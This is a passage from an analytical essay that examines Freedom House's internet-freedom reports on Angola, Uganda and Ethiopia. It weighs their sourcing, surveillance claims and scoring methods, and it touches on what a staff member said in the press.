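Poverty was the main obstacle to access. About 17 percent of Angolans were online in 2012, up from 3 percent five years earlier. Electricity reached only 30 percent of the population, and subscriptions started at $50 a month in a country where more than a third of people lived on less than $2 a day. Ownership was also a problem, because the president's daughter, Isabel dos Santos, held a quarter of Unitel, one of the two mobile operators, and the state oil company held another quarter.

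The figure for content is low because there was no known blocking or filtering. Angolans criticised the president more openly online than in print, although they often avoided discussing land grabs, police brutality and demolitions. During the August 2012 election, they reported irregularities in real time on a monitoring website. The ruling MPLA controlled most of the broadcasters and newspapers that the majority of Angolans relied on.

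oAfrica's *Report finds online freedom in Kenya and in South Africa* lists Angola among the four freest of the survey's 14 African countries. That seems odd, since Freedom House rated Angola's press Not Free. The government probably had little reason to censor a medium that five out of six people didn't use. If so, the score reflects restraint that a large online public had not yet tested.

The points for user rights came partly from attacks on two journalists. In May 2012, a man who said he was a state security agent threatened Antonio Capalandanda, a Voice of America reporter. That December, two unidentified men assaulted Capalandanda and took a camera, a voice recorder and notepads, and in January someone hacked his email. Rafael Marques de Morais, who writes about corruption, had his computer attacked with custom-made malware during a defamation case.

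A cybercrime bill would have let the authorities intercept data from private devices without a warrant and raised the penalty for defamation by a third if it was committed online. The government withdrew the bill in May 2011, moments before the vote, but a minister said that similar clauses would go into the penal code.

### The evidence behind it

The most alarming finding, which came from the exile-run news site Club-K, had the weakest support. Club-K reported that the intelligence services planned to monitor email with German equipment, and that German technicians had helped install it on a military base. Kelly and colleagues write that nobody could corroborate the details by August 2013, and that there was little evidence of illegal interception by the state. Their text dates the Club-K article to April 2013, but the footnote gives April 2012, which is probably an error because that date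 falls before the period the edition covered.

According to the overview essay, all ten African countries had increased their monitoring. Kelly and colleagues defined an increase as new technical capabilities or wider legal authority. Angola's bill had failed, and no other new surveillance power appears in the country report for that year, so Angola's place among the ten seems to depend on Club-K. The country report did not justify stating the increase so confidently.

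Club-K's account later gained support. According to oAfrica's summary of the 2014 edition, inside sources affirmed the German company's role, and further evidence pointed to spyware on the server of at least one major internet provider. Angola's score worsened by four points that year. The 2013 generalisation still wasn't well supported when it appeared, but including Club-K's report with a clear warning looks sound.

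Some of the other sourcing is thin. The prices come from an interview with an unnamed source in Angola, which is understandable. The claim that the internet had eroded the government's control of information relies on a tweet about a Gallup poll. The text cites "an independent analyst" for the statement that mobile and internet companies faced no real competition, which contradicts the International Telecommunication Union. The analyst, identified only in the footnote, was Marques de Morais, who also appears in the report as a victim of hacking. Marques de Morais may well have been right, but the text should have named the source.

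The report also appears to contain an error. Its summary box has "Yes" for the arrest of bloggers or internet users, but the text describes no such arrest. According to the text, officials had used criminal defamation cases against traditional journalists but not, so far, against people writing online.

That changed within three years. Kelly and colleagues had warned in 2013 that violent attacks might spread from traditional journalists to internet users as the internet became more useful to critics. In 2016 Freedom House reported the arrest of a critical Facebook page's administrator and the sedition convictions of 17 young activists, with a single Facebook post as evidence. Kelly and colleagues had warned of violence rather than prosecution, but they were right that internet users might become targets.

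### Uganda and Ethiopia in 2016

Freedom House more usually worked with an outside analyst, as it did with Nalwoga, who drafted the 2016 report *Uganda*. The report begins with the three subtotals and a short list of key developments, each with a reference to the section that covers it in full and gives the evidence.

The main incident was a block on Facebook, Twitter, WhatsApp and mobile money before the February election and again around President Museveni's inauguration in May. Mobile money lets people make payments by phone, so the block also affected Ugandans who never posted about politics. Automated Twitter accounts posing as people steered discussion in Museveni's favour. Ugandans still used social media to expose electoral irregularities.

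Two years earlier there had been no reports of blocking in Uganda, and some users were becoming less afraid to speak online. But there were blocks in 2016, and Uganda's score worsened by six points, the largest decline in the survey that year.

Ethiopia's score worsened by only one point, although the authorities repeatedly disrupted internet and mobile networks, particularly in Oromia during antigovernment protests, and blocked social media several times. The subtotals help explain the difference. The figures below are on the old scale, with Uganda's converted from the new one.

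| Category | Worst possible | Angola, 2013 | Angola, 2016 | Uganda, 2016 | Ethiopia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to access | 25 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 23 |
| Limits on content | 35 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 28 |
| Violations of user rights | 40 | 13 | 19 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | 40 | 42 | 83 |

Freedom House had given Ethiopia 23 of the 25 possible penalty points for access, so another shutdown could add at most two more in that category. A list of the year's steepest declines will therefore tend to feature countries in the middle of the scale, even when people in the worst-scoring countries have had a harder year. A reader would learn about Oromia from the written report.

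Angola's total score rose six points between 2013 and 2016, but the total doesn't show that the rise came entirely from user rights. Small changes in the other two categories cancelled out.

### Press comments, articles and talks

The country reports don't show what Truong said publicly about African internet policy. Freedom House says on its staff page that the New York Times, Quartz, Deutsche Welle, Foreign Policy and others cited Truong's expertise on internet freedom. It gives no dates, headlines or links, and none of the articles has been found, so the date and content of each comment are unknown.

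"Cited" is also vague, since a reporter may have interviewed Truong at length or taken one sentence from a press release. A staff member explaining the survey to a journalist is mostly passing on its findings, but a long interview might include opinions that Freedom House never published. Given Truong's job, the comments were most likely about censorship or surveillance in Africa, but that is a guess.

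No signed opinion article, blog post or recorded talk by Truong has turned up either. The staff page has headings for an expert's writing and media appearances, but both appear to be empty. Truong may have spoken at launches or at the team's training workshops abroad, where a talk could easily leave no public record.
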